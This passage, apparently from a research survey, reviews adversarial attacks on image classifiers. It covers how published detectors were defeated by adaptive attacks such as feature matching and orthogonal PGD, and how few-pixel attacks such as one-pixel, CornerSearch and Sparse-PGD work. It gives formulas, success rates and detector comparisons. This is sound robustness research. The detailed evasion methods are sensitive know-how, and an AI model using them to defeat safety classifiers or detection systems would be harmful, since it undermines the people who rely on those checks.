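An image thus has to resemble a normal member of some class at several depths. In a test that followed the original evaluation, robust accuracy was 75% with changes of up to 8 levels out of 255. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reran that test and explains that the figure is too high because the attack sometimes got stuck. The attack was a version of PGD that used the raw gradient instead of its sign, and it moved some images into regions where the gradient no longer gave a useful direction for changing them.

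### Ten detectors and three attackers

In their 2017 survey, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, including kernel density, dropout uncertainty and Metzen's sub-network. They used the same L2 attack for oblivious, white-box and black-box attackers. Six of the detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against the oblivious attacker. For example, the sub-network caught 99% of images from simple attacks but only 81% of Carlini-Wagner images, and it flagged 28% of normal ones.

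To attack a trained detector with full knowledge, they turned it into an eleventh class. If z_j are the classifier's ten logits and D is the detector's logit, positive for "attacked", the new class gets the logit

z_attacked = (D + 1) · max z_j

Suppose the highest ordinary logit is 10. If D is 0.3, the new class has a logit of 13 and wins. If D is −0.3, it has 7 and loses. An ordinary attack on this combined network, aimed at one of the other ten classes, then has to fool the classifier and the detector at once. Their comparison of the detectors used the average L2 change that the attacker needed:

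| Detector | MNIST (2.05 without a detector) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with a class for attacked images | 2.26 | less than 5% more than without a detector |
| Separate network reading the pixels | 2.31 | less than 5% more |
| Sub-network reading hidden activations | not tested | 34% more |
| Kernel density | 3.81 | failed against the oblivious attack |
| Dropout uncertainty | 3.68 | about five times as much |

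Dropout uncertainty did best overall. It still detected 60% of adversarial examples made with the eleventh-class attack, because the uncertainty comes from probabilities, which vary so widely that no single weight in the loss works well. Carlini and Wagner then fixed several random choices of neurons to switch off, and looked for an image to which all the resulting networks would give the same wrong label. This succeeded 98% of the time. The change to a CIFAR-10 image was about five times as large as before, but people still couldn't see it.

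Their conclusion that nobody knew of an intrinsic property of adversarial examples rests partly on cases in which an apparent one turned out to be a property of the dataset. One detector used principal component analysis, which splits images into patterns ordered by how much they contribute to the variation among normal images. Attacked MNIST digits had unusual values for the last components because the pixels around the border of an MNIST image are almost always black, and attacks changed them slightly. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving those pixels alone, and attacked and normal images did not differ in this way on CIFAR-10, where pictures have no such border.

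Kernel density was the best detector on MNIST. It treats low density as a sign of an adversarial example, but on CIFAR-10 the closest adversarial example had a higher density than the original photograph for 80% of test images. Feinman and colleagues had found a lower density for 92% of their Carlini-Wagner images, but they had used a different network and the L0 version of the attack, with an average L2 distance of 2.70. Whether density rises or falls evidently depends on how the attacker makes the examples.

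### Copying a representation

A high density is not so strange for an image that an attacker has pushed towards the wrong class. In the two-value example, a truck altered to have the values (0, 0) would score 0, which is better than any real frog that isn't exactly average. An attacker who would rather not look too typical can choose one real frog, x_t, and search for an altered truck x′ that minimises

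‖φ(x′) − φ(x_t)‖²

If the match is perfect, φ(x′) = φ(x_t), and so s(φ(x′)) = s(φ(x_t)) for every function s. Kernel density, LID, Mahalanobis distance and the output of a trained sub-network are all functions of φ when they use that layer alone. Each must therefore give the altered truck the same score as the real frog, and more training data or a better formula cannot change that. The later layers also compute their values from φ, so the classifier labels the truck "frog" as well. Matching the logits, which defeated the noise test, is the same attack at the last layer.

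Tramèr and colleagues used this attack on a generative classifier, another of the thirteen defences they tested. This kind of classifier models what the inputs of each class usually look like, chooses the class that makes the input most likely, and can refuse inputs that are unlikely under every class. On CIFAR-10, this one modelled the features from an ordinary trained network instead of the pixels. The researchers altered each image until its features matched those of a normal image from another class, so they did not have to attack the probability model. The attack succeeded every time.

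The attack works only if it can reach a close match within the limit on pixel changes. That is easy in ordinary networks, but Engstrom and colleagues found it much harder in an adversarially trained one. The argument also covers only the layer that the attacker matches. Earlier layers may still resemble a truck's, so a detector that checks whether the layers agree, as NIC does, can use information that the matched layer lacks. Adding layers to a distance score helps less if the detector scores each layer separately, because an early representation typical of trucks and a late one typical of frogs are each normal on their own.

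### Fooling the classifier and the detector in turn

When an attacker has no single image to copy, the usual method is to minimise a weighted sum,

L(x′) + λ · g(x′)

where L is low when the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker wants, and g is the detector's score. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, argue that this often makes detectors look stronger than they are. With a large λ, the search may push the detector's score far below the threshold while the label is still "truck". With a small λ, it may make the network extremely confident of "frog" while the detector still fires. They call this perturbation waste, since part of the permitted change goes towards a goal the attacker has already met. The best λ may also differ between images, and even between the start and the end of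 one search.

They proposed two changes to PGD. In the selective version, each step lowers only L if the image does not yet have the wanted label, and only g if it does, so there is no λ to choose.

The goals may conflict, however, so that each step undoes the last. The orthogonal version removes the conflicting part of each step. Let a be the step that would most help to fool the classifier and b the step that would most help to fool the detector. When the label still needs to change, the attacker takes

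a − (a · b / ‖b‖²) b

and when it is already wrong, the attacker swaps a and b. For example, if a is (3, 1) and b is (−2, 2), then a · b is −4, so taking a in full would make the detector more suspicious. The formula gives (2, 2), which still helps to fool the classifier but, for a small enough step, leaves the detector's score almost unchanged.

Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four published detectors that nobody had yet broken. Two of them use hidden activations. Dense-Layer-Analysis trains a second network on the activations of the classifier's fully connected layers, much as Metzen and colleagues had done at an earlier layer. The honeypot defence trains the classifier to respond to planted patterns, in the hope that attacks will drift towards them, and flags images whose activations resemble those that the patterns produce. The third detector compares the classifier's predictions with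 those of a second network that includes an image transform, and the fourth uses steganalysis, a set of statistics on neighbouring pixels developed to find hidden messages. These are the shares of attacks that produced a chosen wrong label and escaped detection, at a false positive rate of 5%:

| Detector | Designers' attacks, limit 0.01 | Better of the new attacks, limit 0.01 | Better of the new attacks, limit 0.031 |
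|---|---|---|---|
| Dense-Layer-Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Honeypots | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Comparison of two networks | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 100% |

At the usual limit of 8 levels, or 0.031, classification accuracy and the detection rate were both 0% for all four detectors. The researchers who designed Dense-Layer-Analysis and the honeypot defence confirmed that the images escaped their detectors. The evidence for steganalysis is slightly less direct, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector, replacing its final stage with a small neural network.

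At the smaller limit, Dense-Layer-Analysis kept some of its protection. The selective attack succeeded 83% of the time and the orthogonal attack only 37%, so removing the conflict between goals did not always improve the attack. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method to new detectors without adapting it.

### Inconsistency between layers

Designers have since looked for signals that are harder to copy. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Sanggeon Yun and colleagues studied how a change to the pixels grows as it passes through the network. If d_k is the average squared change per activation value at layer k, the growth at the next step is

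A_k = d_{k+1} / d_k

They measured this for 12 combinations of dataset and network. Cropping, flipping or adding random noise produced abnormally large growth somewhere in the network for 3.6% of images, while ordinary attacks did so for 87.5%. In attacked images, a single step from one layer to the next accounted for 70% of the total growth on average.

A detector in use has no unaltered copy to compare with, so it can't compute A_k. Yun and colleagues instead trained small networks on normal images to reconstruct each of several earlier layers from the last hidden layer, z_L. The error at layer k is

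e_k(x) = ‖z_k(x) − R_k(z_L(x))‖²

where z_k is the actual representation and R_k the reconstruction. The recovery score is high when the errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. This makes it harder to get away with copying one layer. If an altered truck has a real frog's last layer, R_k reconstructs a frog's earlier layers, while the actual ones may still look like a truck's.

The full detector adds the test that compares shifts in the prediction and the hidden layers under image transformations. It converts both scores to a common scale, using their distribution on normal images, and adds their squares. Apart from the networks and transformations it has to learn, it needs only normal images. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 99.85% against FGSM and 99.99% against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Its AUC was lower, at 95.95%, against an attack that uses random search instead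 of gradients.

Of the images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, the system handled 33.7% properly under the orthogonal attack, with a limit of 8 levels and a false positive rate of 5%. Yun and colleagues list 0% for Dense-Layer-Analysis and the other three detectors in the same test. An older method, PGD on an ordinary weighted sum, was more effective against the system, reducing its figure to between 20.7% and 23.4%, depending on λ. An attacker who tried every λ on each image and kept any success would presumably do better.

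For 99.8% of the images examined, the direction that best helped to fool the classifier also raised the recovery score, so fooling the classifier conflicted, at least locally, with keeping that score low. This makes evasion harder but not impossible, as the figures of about 20% show.

Yun and colleagues got a much better result by putting the detector on an adversarially trained classifier. The system then handled 93.3% to 93.6% of images properly under the same weighted-sum attack. This is the most promising result for this family of detectors, and it agrees with the finding that adversarially trained networks resist matching. A result this high needs a tougher test, because by Tramèr's hardness result it would imply a classifier about as robust at half the distance. The attack used only three values of λ, and Yun and colleagues leave stronger attacks on the detector to future work.

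### Relations between layers and a change of classifier

A detector that reads hidden layers has a practical drawback, because replacing the classifier changes the activations and the detector stops working. *GraphRectify* describes a way to keep part of the old detector. It takes the activations from four stages of the network, averages each over the area of the image, and converts each result into a list of 128 numbers, which forms one node of a small graph. The connection A_ij between two nodes is stronger the more similar their lists are. A graph neural network combines the nodes, and the detector uses the resulting lists h_i, the connections themselves and a measure of disagreement between connected nodes,

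E = ¼ · sum over i and j of A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

When the operator installs a new classifier, the graph network stays fixed. Only the conversion of activations into nodes and a small correction change. The correction uses the old classifier's nodes as a reference, so both classifiers have to process every image.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested this on three datasets and three changes of classifier, with attacks aimed at the classifier and detector together. The adapted detector had an average AUC of 87.7%, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier and 29.9% for the old detector without adaptation. With only 1% of the training data, the detector trained from scratch did better, at 78.9% compared with 76.4%.

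These figures show that part of a detector can still work after a change of classifier, but they are weaker evidence that it can withstand an attack. The attacks gave both goals a fixed weight of 1, so perturbation waste could have affected them. The results suggest that it did, because the AUC rose with the number of steps, from 83.6% against a single large step to 87.4% against 20 steps of PGD and 91.2% against a more elaborate attack of 100 steps. More steps towards the same goals should make an attack stronger and lower the AUC. The longer attacks may have used much of their perturbation to make the classifier more confidently wrong.

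Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not try the selective or orthogonal attack, and they give no detection rates at low false positive rates. With a fixed threshold, the detector correctly classified 70.8% of images as normal or attacked. A detector with an AUC of 87.7% could still have a low detection rate in use, as their verifier did despite its own AUC.

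## How attacks that change only a few pixels work

Most of the attacks described so far change nearly every pixel slightly. An attacker with an L0 limit may change only a few pixels, perhaps 20 of the 1,024 in a CIFAR-10 image, but may give each any colour. The result looks more like dead pixels on a screen than faint noise.

### What the limit permits

On a scale from 0 to 1, shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is a change with an L2 length of √(3,072 × (8/255)²), or 1.74. Turning one black pixel white has almost the same L2 length, √3 or 1.73, but is about 32 times as large in L-infinity. Turning 20 black pixels white has an L2 length of √60, or 7.7. Changing one mid-grey pixel has an L2 length of at most 0.87, because each of its three values starts at 0.5 and can move by only 0.5.

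A one-pixel limit also differs from an L-infinity limit in the shape of the set of images it permits. The set permitted under an L-infinity limit is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two permitted images is also permitted. This isn't true under a one-pixel limit. If one attacker whitens the top left pixel and another whitens the bottom right, the average of their two images has two changed pixels. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) illustrates this with an image of only three grey pixels, which is a point in three-dimensional space. A one-pixel attack can search three lines that cross at that point, and a two-pixel attack can search the three planes that each contain two of those lines.

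PGD works poorly under an L0 limit. After each step it has to project the image back to the nearest permitted one, which means keeping the few pixels with the most useful changes and restoring all the others. Croce and Hein (2019) worked out this projection in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* and called the resulting attack PGD₀. It is fast, but Zhong and Liu observe in *Sparse-PGD* that it easily gets stuck, because the projection often moves the image in a quite different direction from the gradient.

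The attacker has to decide which pixels to change and what colours to give them. There are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels from an image of 1,024, even before choosing colours. Finding the smallest set that works is NP-hard (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018, *SparseFool*), so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Practical attacks therefore look for a small set that works, though it may not be the smallest.

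The gradient is also less help than usual, because it describes the effect of very small changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives a bound on the error. Let m be the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, so that the attack succeeds when m falls below zero. If g is the gradient of m with respect to one pixel's three colour values, and v is the change to those values, then

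|Δm − g · v| ≤ λ‖v‖² / 2 ≤ 3λ / 2

Here Δm is the true change in the margin, g · v is the change that the gradient predicts, and λ measures how quickly the gradient changes with the pixel's colour. When a pixel changes by only 2 levels out of 255 per colour, the usual step in a dense attack, the bound is about 16,000 times smaller than for a change from black to white.

The predictions are poor in practice. On nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between the predicted and true effects of changing one more pixel was between 0.10 and 0.28. On five ImageNet networks, it was between −0.21 and 0.04. In two of the ImageNet networks, the researchers looked at the 0.1% of pixels with the largest predicted effects. Changing one of these pixels was predicted to lower the margin by 0.07 or 0.08 on average, but it raised the margin by 0.02 to 0.05.

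### Earlier attacks

One of the first sparse attacks was the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published in 2016. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, explain how it works. For a target class t, it gives each value x_i in the image a score

S_i = (∂z_t / ∂x_i) · |sum over k ≠ t of ∂z_k / ∂x_i|

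where z_k is the logit of class k. The score is zero if raising the value would lower the target's logit or raise the sum of the others. Suppose the target is frog. A value that raises frog's logit at a rate of 2 and lowers the sum of the others at a rate of 3 scores 6, while one that raises frog's logit at a rate of 5 but also raises the others scores 0. The attack increases the highest-scoring value by a fixed amount, computes the scores again and continues until the label changes. In its original tests it succeeded 97% of the time and changed 4.02% of the values on average.

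Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack starts by changing many pixels and then reduces the number. It runs their L2 attack, restores the pixels whose changes contribute least to the wrong label, and repeats the process with the remaining pixels. It finds much smaller sets of pixels than JSMA does, but Combey and colleagues note that it was about 20 times slower on small images.

Su and colleagues' attack changes only one pixel. It chooses the change by differential evolution, a search method that improves a population of candidate solutions, and doesn't use the gradient. Each of the 400 candidates consists of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. In each round, the attack combines existing candidates to produce 400 new ones, and each new candidate replaces its predecessor if it gives the target class a higher probability. The search ends after at most 100 rounds.

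Most ordinary photographs kept their labels when the attack by Su and colleagues could change only one pixel. The attack changed the labels of 23% to 35% of correctly labelled images from the original CIFAR-10 test set. On ImageNet it changed the labels of 16% of images, against an older network that labelled only 57% of unaltered images correctly. The often-quoted figure of 64% to 73%, depending on the network, comes from a version of CIFAR-10 prepared for a Kaggle competition, which contains blurred, rotated and otherwise degraded pictures. That figure also counts images that the networks had already mislabelled. The competition images were so fragile that random changes to random pixels also changed the labels of 50% and 42% of them on two of the networks, though only 16% on the third.

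SparseFool replaces the count of changed pixels with the L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes, which is convex and much easier to minimise. It first uses an L2 attack to find a nearby point on the decision boundary, and treats the boundary there as flat. It then changes the single value that moves the image towards this flat boundary fastest. If that value reaches black or full brightness before the image reaches the boundary, it changes the next most effective value. Real boundaries curve, so the attack may have to repeat these steps from the new image.

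Limits on brightness matter much more for these attacks than for dense ones, whose changes are usually too small to push many values out of range. Modas and colleagues found that an earlier L1 attack fooled an ImageNet network almost every time by changing 0.037% of the pixels, but it used impossible colours. When they clipped the values to the valid range, the success rate fell to 13%. SparseFool fooled four ImageNet networks every time with valid colours, taking 5 to 10 seconds per image and changing a median of between 0.14% and 0.29% of the pixels.

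CornerSearch, by Croce and Hein, needs only the network's logits. It tries each pixel in each of the eight extreme colours, in which red, green and blue are each either 0 or 1. For a CIFAR-10 image that makes 8,192 trial images. If none of them changes the label, the attack ranks the trials by their effect on the logits and combines changes from the top 100. It picks them at random but favours the best, so that the first is 199 times as likely to be picked as the hundredth. It starts with pairs and gradually increases the number of pixels. On one CIFAR-10 network, this was far more economical than the older methods:

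| Attack | Success rate | Median pixels changed | Mean pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 100% | 47 | 54.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 100% | 11 | 16.6 |
| SparseFool | 100% | 12 | 16.1 |
| CornerSearch | 99.6% | 2 | 2.8 |

Pixels in extreme colours are easy to see, so Croce and Hein also designed a version of their attack whose changes are harder to see. For each pixel, it measures how much the colours vary among the immediate neighbours to the left and right, and among those above and below, and takes the smaller figure. The most the pixel can change is proportional to the square root of that figure, and it changes mostly in brightness instead of hue. A pixel in a clear sky or on a perfectly straight horizontal or vertical edge can't change at all, while one in fur or gravel can change somewhat.

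Attacks are much weaker when the changes must be hard for a person to see. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that labelled 88% of unaltered images correctly, CornerSearch reduced accuracy to 2.2% by changing up to ten pixels to any colour. Under the visibility limits, the best attack could change up to 100 pixels but reduced accuracy only to 27.6%.

### Current attacks

Older attacks mostly search for the smallest set of pixels they can change to fool the network. Newer ones usually limit the number of pixels in advance and try to fool the network within that limit, which makes classifiers easier to compare.

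Sparse-PGD separates the two decisions. Zhong and Liu write the change as

δ = p ⊙ m

where p holds a proposed colour change for every pixel, m is a mask with a 1 for each pixel the attack will change and a 0 for each of the others, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. PGD can update p in the usual way, since any valid colour is allowed. The mask is harder because it can't change gradually. The attack therefore keeps a continuous score for each pixel, adjusts the scores with the gradient, and puts a 1 in the mask for the 20 highest. If the mask stays the same for three steps without success, the attack starts again with random scores.

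One version of the attack updates the proposed colours only for the pixels in the current mask, and the other updates them for all pixels, so that a pixel already has a promising colour if it enters the mask later. Zhong and Liu run both versions together with Sparse-RS, an earlier attack that needs no gradient, and call the combination sparse-AutoAttack. They count an image as broken if any of the three attacks succeeds. Sparse-RS swaps some of the chosen pixels for random others, gives the new ones random extreme colours, and keeps the swap if the classifier's loss moves in the direction the attacker wants.

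GreedyPixel, which Hanrui Wang and colleagues published in 2025, ranks the pixels by their gradients on the unaltered image, then sets them one at a time in that order. It never updates the ranking, so it can't correct a poor one.

The newest of these attacks is the gradient-guided random search in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. It keeps a set of pixels and their colours. At each step it replaces some of them with the same number of new ones, using the gradient to guide the swap, and runs the altered image through the network. It accepts the swap only if the margin has actually fallen, regardless of the gradient.

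To score a new pixel, the attack assumes that each colour value will move to 0 or 1, whichever the gradient suggests will reduce the margin, and adds up the predicted reductions. Suppose a pixel has the colour values 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the gradient of the margin for them is −1, 0.5 and −2. The new colour is then 1, 0 and 1, and the predicted reduction is 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.3. A higher score makes a pixel only moderately more likely to enter the set. A pixel whose score is a standard deviation above the mean is 1.28 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. The attack follows the gradient more closely when it chooses which pixels to drop, because the measurements showed that the predictions for dropping pixels are often more reliable. It also doesn't propose a pixel again until it has accepted some other swap or nearly run out of pixels to try.

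A simplified case in the paper shows why checking each swap matters. Suppose 50 of the 1,024 pixels are helpful, the attacker can change 20 pixels and needs ten of them to be helpful, and the gradient gives no information about which pixels are helpful. An attack that accepts every new set will find a successful one at most once in about 70 million steps. An attack that keeps only the swaps that help needs about 300 steps on average. Real gradients are seldom this uninformative, but checking swaps also made a large difference in experiments. When the researchers made their attack accept every swap, its failure rate on CIFAR-10 images rose by between 11.5 and 29.2 percentage points.

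These are the shares of all test images that each network still labelled correctly under attack. The Sparse-PGD column gives the better of its two versions, and a range covers several networks:

| Classifier | Pixel limit | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | GreedyPixel | Gradient-guided random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 61.1% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 36.8% | 0.1% |
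| CIFAR-10, trained on L-infinity attacks | 20 | 9–10% | 6–16% | 48–61% | 3–9% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L2 attacks | 20 | 6–15% | 11–18% | 58–69% | 6–12% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on few-pixel attacks (TRADES) | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 42.2% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, trained on L-infinity attacks, convolutional | 50 | 5–11% | 7–10% | 19–34% | 4–8% |
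| ImageNet, trained on L-infinity attacks, transformer | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 58.6% | 26.4% |

Fifty pixels are about 0.1% of an ImageNet picture at the size these networks use. The figures for GreedyPixel may understate its strength, because its designers built it for attackers who can only query the network, and the researchers shortened its list of pixels to fit the limit.

Gradient-guided random search needs less than half as much computation as the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble. In 17 of 18 main comparisons, it was either stronger than the ensemble or within one percentage point of it. The exception was a network trained on L2 attacks, which kept 6.4% accuracy against gradient-guided random search and 4.7% against the ensemble.

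### How well training protects a classifier

Adversarial training on dense attacks gives little protection against sparse ones. Zhong and Liu ran sparse-AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 networks with different kinds of training:

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | With 15 pixels changed | With 20 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0% | 0% |
| On L-infinity attacks (four networks) | 85–92% | 11–13% | 5–7% |
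| On L2 attacks (four networks) | 90–95% | 14–26% | 5–14% |
| On L1 attacks (two networks) | 76–81% | 28–29% | 17% |
| On Sparse-PGD | 81–85% | 37.6% | 36.2% |
| On Sparse-PGD, with TRADES | 90% | 63.7% | 61.7% |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on normal images against keeping the network's output steady under attack. It gave the best result by a wide margin, and accuracy on unaltered images was only about four points lower than with ordinary training. Zhong and Liu trained these networks on attacks that could change more pixels than the attacks used in testing. Another network they trained, on larger photographs from a hundred ImageNet classes, kept 61.2% accuracy when the attacks could change 200 pixels.

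A stronger attack can still lower these figures. For the best CIFAR-10 network, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports 61.3% accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack and 58.0% under the new attack. A close variant run for 2.3 times as many steps lowered it to 55.3%. A weak attack can greatly overstate a network's robustness. In an older example, a network that Zhong and Liu trained on PGD₀ kept 61.1% accuracy against PGD₀ itself at 20 pixels, about as high as the best result in the table, but only 4.5% against sparse-AutoAttack.

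### Full access and query access

For dense attacks, an attacker who has the weights usually does much better than one who can only send queries. For sparse attacks the difference is smaller, and sometimes the attacker with only queries does better. Sparse-RS, which needs only queries, did slightly better than Sparse-PGD on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a limit of five pixels. It did worse on the networks trained on L2 attacks and on the ImageNet transformer, where there are about 50,000 pixels to choose from and random guesses are rarely right.

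The largest differences are on the two CIFAR-10 classifiers that were trained against Sparse-PGD. With a limit of 20 pixels, the classifier trained with TRADES still labelled 80.5% of images correctly under Sparse-PGD, but 61.4% under Sparse-RS. For the classifier trained without TRADES, the figures were 75.0% and 35.2%. In both networks, the pixels that the gradient ranked highest tended to be worse choices for the attacker than the ones it ranked lower. This misleads an attack that follows the gradient at every step, but Sparse-RS is unaffected because it does not use the gradient.

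Access to the weights doesn't hurt an attacker who checks each step. Gradient-guided random search was never weaker than Sparse-RS in the 18 main comparisons. It was 3.4 points stronger on the TRADES network, although the researchers found no sign in their measurements of single swaps that the gradient would help there, and they don't explain the result.

Full access to the network also reduces the number of attempts an attack needs. Against a network trained on L-infinity attacks, Zhong and Liu found that successful Sparse-PGD attacks took 274 steps on average, while successful Sparse-RS attacks took 691 queries. The total computation was similar, because each Sparse-PGD step also computes a gradient and so takes about as much computation as three queries. But Sparse-PGD performed much better when both attacks were limited to fewer than 1,000 attempts.

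The query attacks described here, Sparse-RS, CornerSearch and the one-pixel attack, all use the network's scores or probabilities to tell whether a change has helped. An attacker who sees only labels can instead make examples on a substitute network and rely on them also fooling the target, which is called transfer. When Zhong and Liu made 20-pixel examples on one undefended CIFAR-10 network and tried them on another of a different design, 40% to 57% of those from Sparse-PGD worked, compared with 28% to 37% of those from Sparse-RS. Transfer was less common for SparseFool on ImageNet, where 8% to 28% of the examples fooled a second network.

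### Between sparse and smooth changes

There is a range of norms between those that favour a few large changes and those that favour many small ones. For a number p of at least 1, the Lp norm of a change δ is

‖δ‖_p = (sum over i of |δ_i|^p)^(1/p)

Changing one value by 1 has an L1 norm of 1, and so does changing 100 values by 0.01 each. In the Lp norm with p = 1.5, the spread-out change measures 0.22, and with p = 2 it measures 0.1, while the single change still measures 1. As p rises, an attacker with a fixed limit on the norm gains more from spreading the change out.

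In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) studied values of p from 1 to 2 on nine kinds of network and four collections of images. They adjusted each limit so that every attack reduced accuracy to about a third of its normal level, then measured how concentrated and how smooth the changes were. A change counts as smooth if blurring it alters it little. Values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between concentration and smoothness. Smoothness stopped improving at about 1.4, and concentration fell steeply above that.

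Concentration also peaked at p near 1.3 instead of at p = 1, as one would expect. Duhme and colleagues attribute this mainly to the attack algorithm, since they had to use a different one at p = 1. Their measures of concentration leave out tiny changes to many pixels, so the attacks are not few-pixel attacks in the L0 sense. With p close to 1, attacks on some transformers changed a large share of the pixels, and after adversarial training the attacks had to change almost the whole image.

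Duhme and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training works particularly well against sparse attacks may hold for attacks with an L1 limit, but it doesn't hold for attacks with a limit on the number of pixels. The two networks that Zhong and Liu tested after training on L1 attacks kept only 17% accuracy when an attacker could change 20 pixels to any colour.

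## Whether and why few-pixel attacks escape detectors

By changing 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker can usually fool even a classifier trained to resist dense attacks. It is tempting to infer that the same attacker can also get past detectors, since researchers developed many of them with dense attacks in mind. The argument has three premises:

1. The designers fitted the detector to traces that dense attacks leave.
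2. Sparse attacks do not leave those traces.
3. Sparse attacks do not leave any other trace that the detector measures.

If all three are true of a detector, a sparse attack will get past it even if the attacker doesn't know the detector exists. But a detector fitted to dense attacks may catch sparse ones through some other trace they leave, and a detector fitted only to normal images may still miss them. Su and colleagues, who designed the one-pixel attack, did not expect it to have a special advantage against detectors.

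### Detectors fitted to dense attacks

The noise test and the one-per-class ensembles both depend on dense attacks. Roth and colleagues set the noise test's thresholds with examples from L-infinity PGD. They thought its results on L2 attacks would probably improve if they used L2 examples instead, so the thresholds are at least partly specific to one kind of attack.

Yin and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 detectors, one for each class, only on changes of up to 8 levels per colour value. Turning a single pixel from black to white exceeds that limit.

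A simple case shows why training within one limit may not help within another. Suppose a detector's score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 colour values in an image. An attacker who can move every value by 8/255 can raise the score by 3.1% of the sum of the weights' absolute values. An attacker who can move only 20 pixels (60 values), but can move each value anywhere between 0 and 1, can raise it by up to the sum of those 60 weights' absolute values. If all the weights are equally large, that is 60/3,072 of the total, or 2.0%, and the dense attack is stronger. If the best 20 pixels carry more than 3.1% of the total, the sparse attack is stronger. Training against the dense attack keeps the total down but does not spread it evenly across the weights.

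Deep networks are more complicated, but classifiers do show this weakness. Those that Zhong and Liu tested after training on L-infinity attacks had little protection against sparse ones. Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, compared seven kinds of network and some defences under both L0 and L-infinity limits. They found that measured robustness could differ greatly between the two norms, and recommend testing with both. These results are about classification, so they support the argument about one-per-class detectors only by analogy, but the analogy is fairly close because each of those detectors is an ordinary network with the same kind of training.

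Detectors based on distance and density differ in the images they learn from. Many have a final stage that learns from attacked images, which can come from sparse attacks as well as dense ones. Feinman and colleagues, for example, included images from JSMA, a sparse attack, when they developed the kernel density detector. Other detectors in this family, such as NIC, learn only from normal images.

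### Why thinning an attack does not make it sparse

Roth and colleagues ran one experiment that looks like a test of sparse attacks. They took the change that PGD had made to an image, kept each of its 3,072 values with probability q, and set the rest to zero. As q rose, the attack fooled the classifier more often and the noise test flagged more of the images. With relabelling, the system made up for the classifier's growing loss of accuracy over the whole range of q they tried.

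Thinning an attack weakens it but doesn't make it much like a sparse attack. With q at 0.5, about 896 of the 1,024 pixels still change, because a pixel stays the same only if all three of its colour values do. To leave about 20 changed pixels, q would have to be about 0.0065. Each changed value would still differ from the original by at most 8 levels, so the whole change would have an L2 length of about 0.14, compared with up to 7.7 for 20 pixels that go from black to white. The 20 pixels would also be chosen at random, whereas a sparse attack searches for the most effective pixels and chooses new colours for them. Such a small, random change would rarely fool the classifier, and an image that is still classified correctly doesn't count as an attack that escaped the detector.

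The other attacks in the main experiments had L-infinity or L2 limits, so the results don't show how well the noise test handles real sparse attacks. It might do well, because many sparse attacks stop as soon as the label changes, like the usual Carlini-Wagner attack, and the test caught most of that attack's images. But Roth and colleagues expected noise to move an attacked image towards its true class partly because the image was so close to its original. Sparse attacks can move an image further, since changing twenty pixels from mid-grey to an extreme colour gives a change with an L2 length of 3.9, more than twice the maximum under the usual L-infinity limit.

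### What a few pixels change inside a network

Ma and colleagues compared NIC with three other kinds of detector on both dense and sparse attacks, all by attackers who ignored the detectors. They also ran NIC's two kinds of check separately. These are the detection rates for one dense attack, FGSM, and for two sparse ones, with the false positive rates on CIFAR-10 in the last column:

| Detector | FGSM, CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner L0, CIFAR-10 | JSMA, CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner L0, ImageNet | False positives, CIFAR-10 |
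|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC, value checks only | 100% | 63% | 58% | 29% | 1.2% |
| NIC, provenance checks only | 52% | 98% | 94% | 100% | 2.6% |
| NIC, both | 100% | 98% | 94% | 100% | 3.8% |
| Denoiser | 100% | 76% | 72% | 81% | 6.4% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 94% | 90% | 92% | 79% | 5.6% |
| Feature squeezing | 21% | 98% | 84% | 98% | 4.9% |

The best evidence that sparse attacks can escape detection comes from the value checks, which caught every FGSM image on CIFAR-10 but missed more than a third of the sparse examples there and 71% of those on ImageNet. The sparse attacks in the table aimed for a fixed wrong class. When the L0 attack aimed for the least likely class on ImageNet instead, the value checks caught only 12% of its images.

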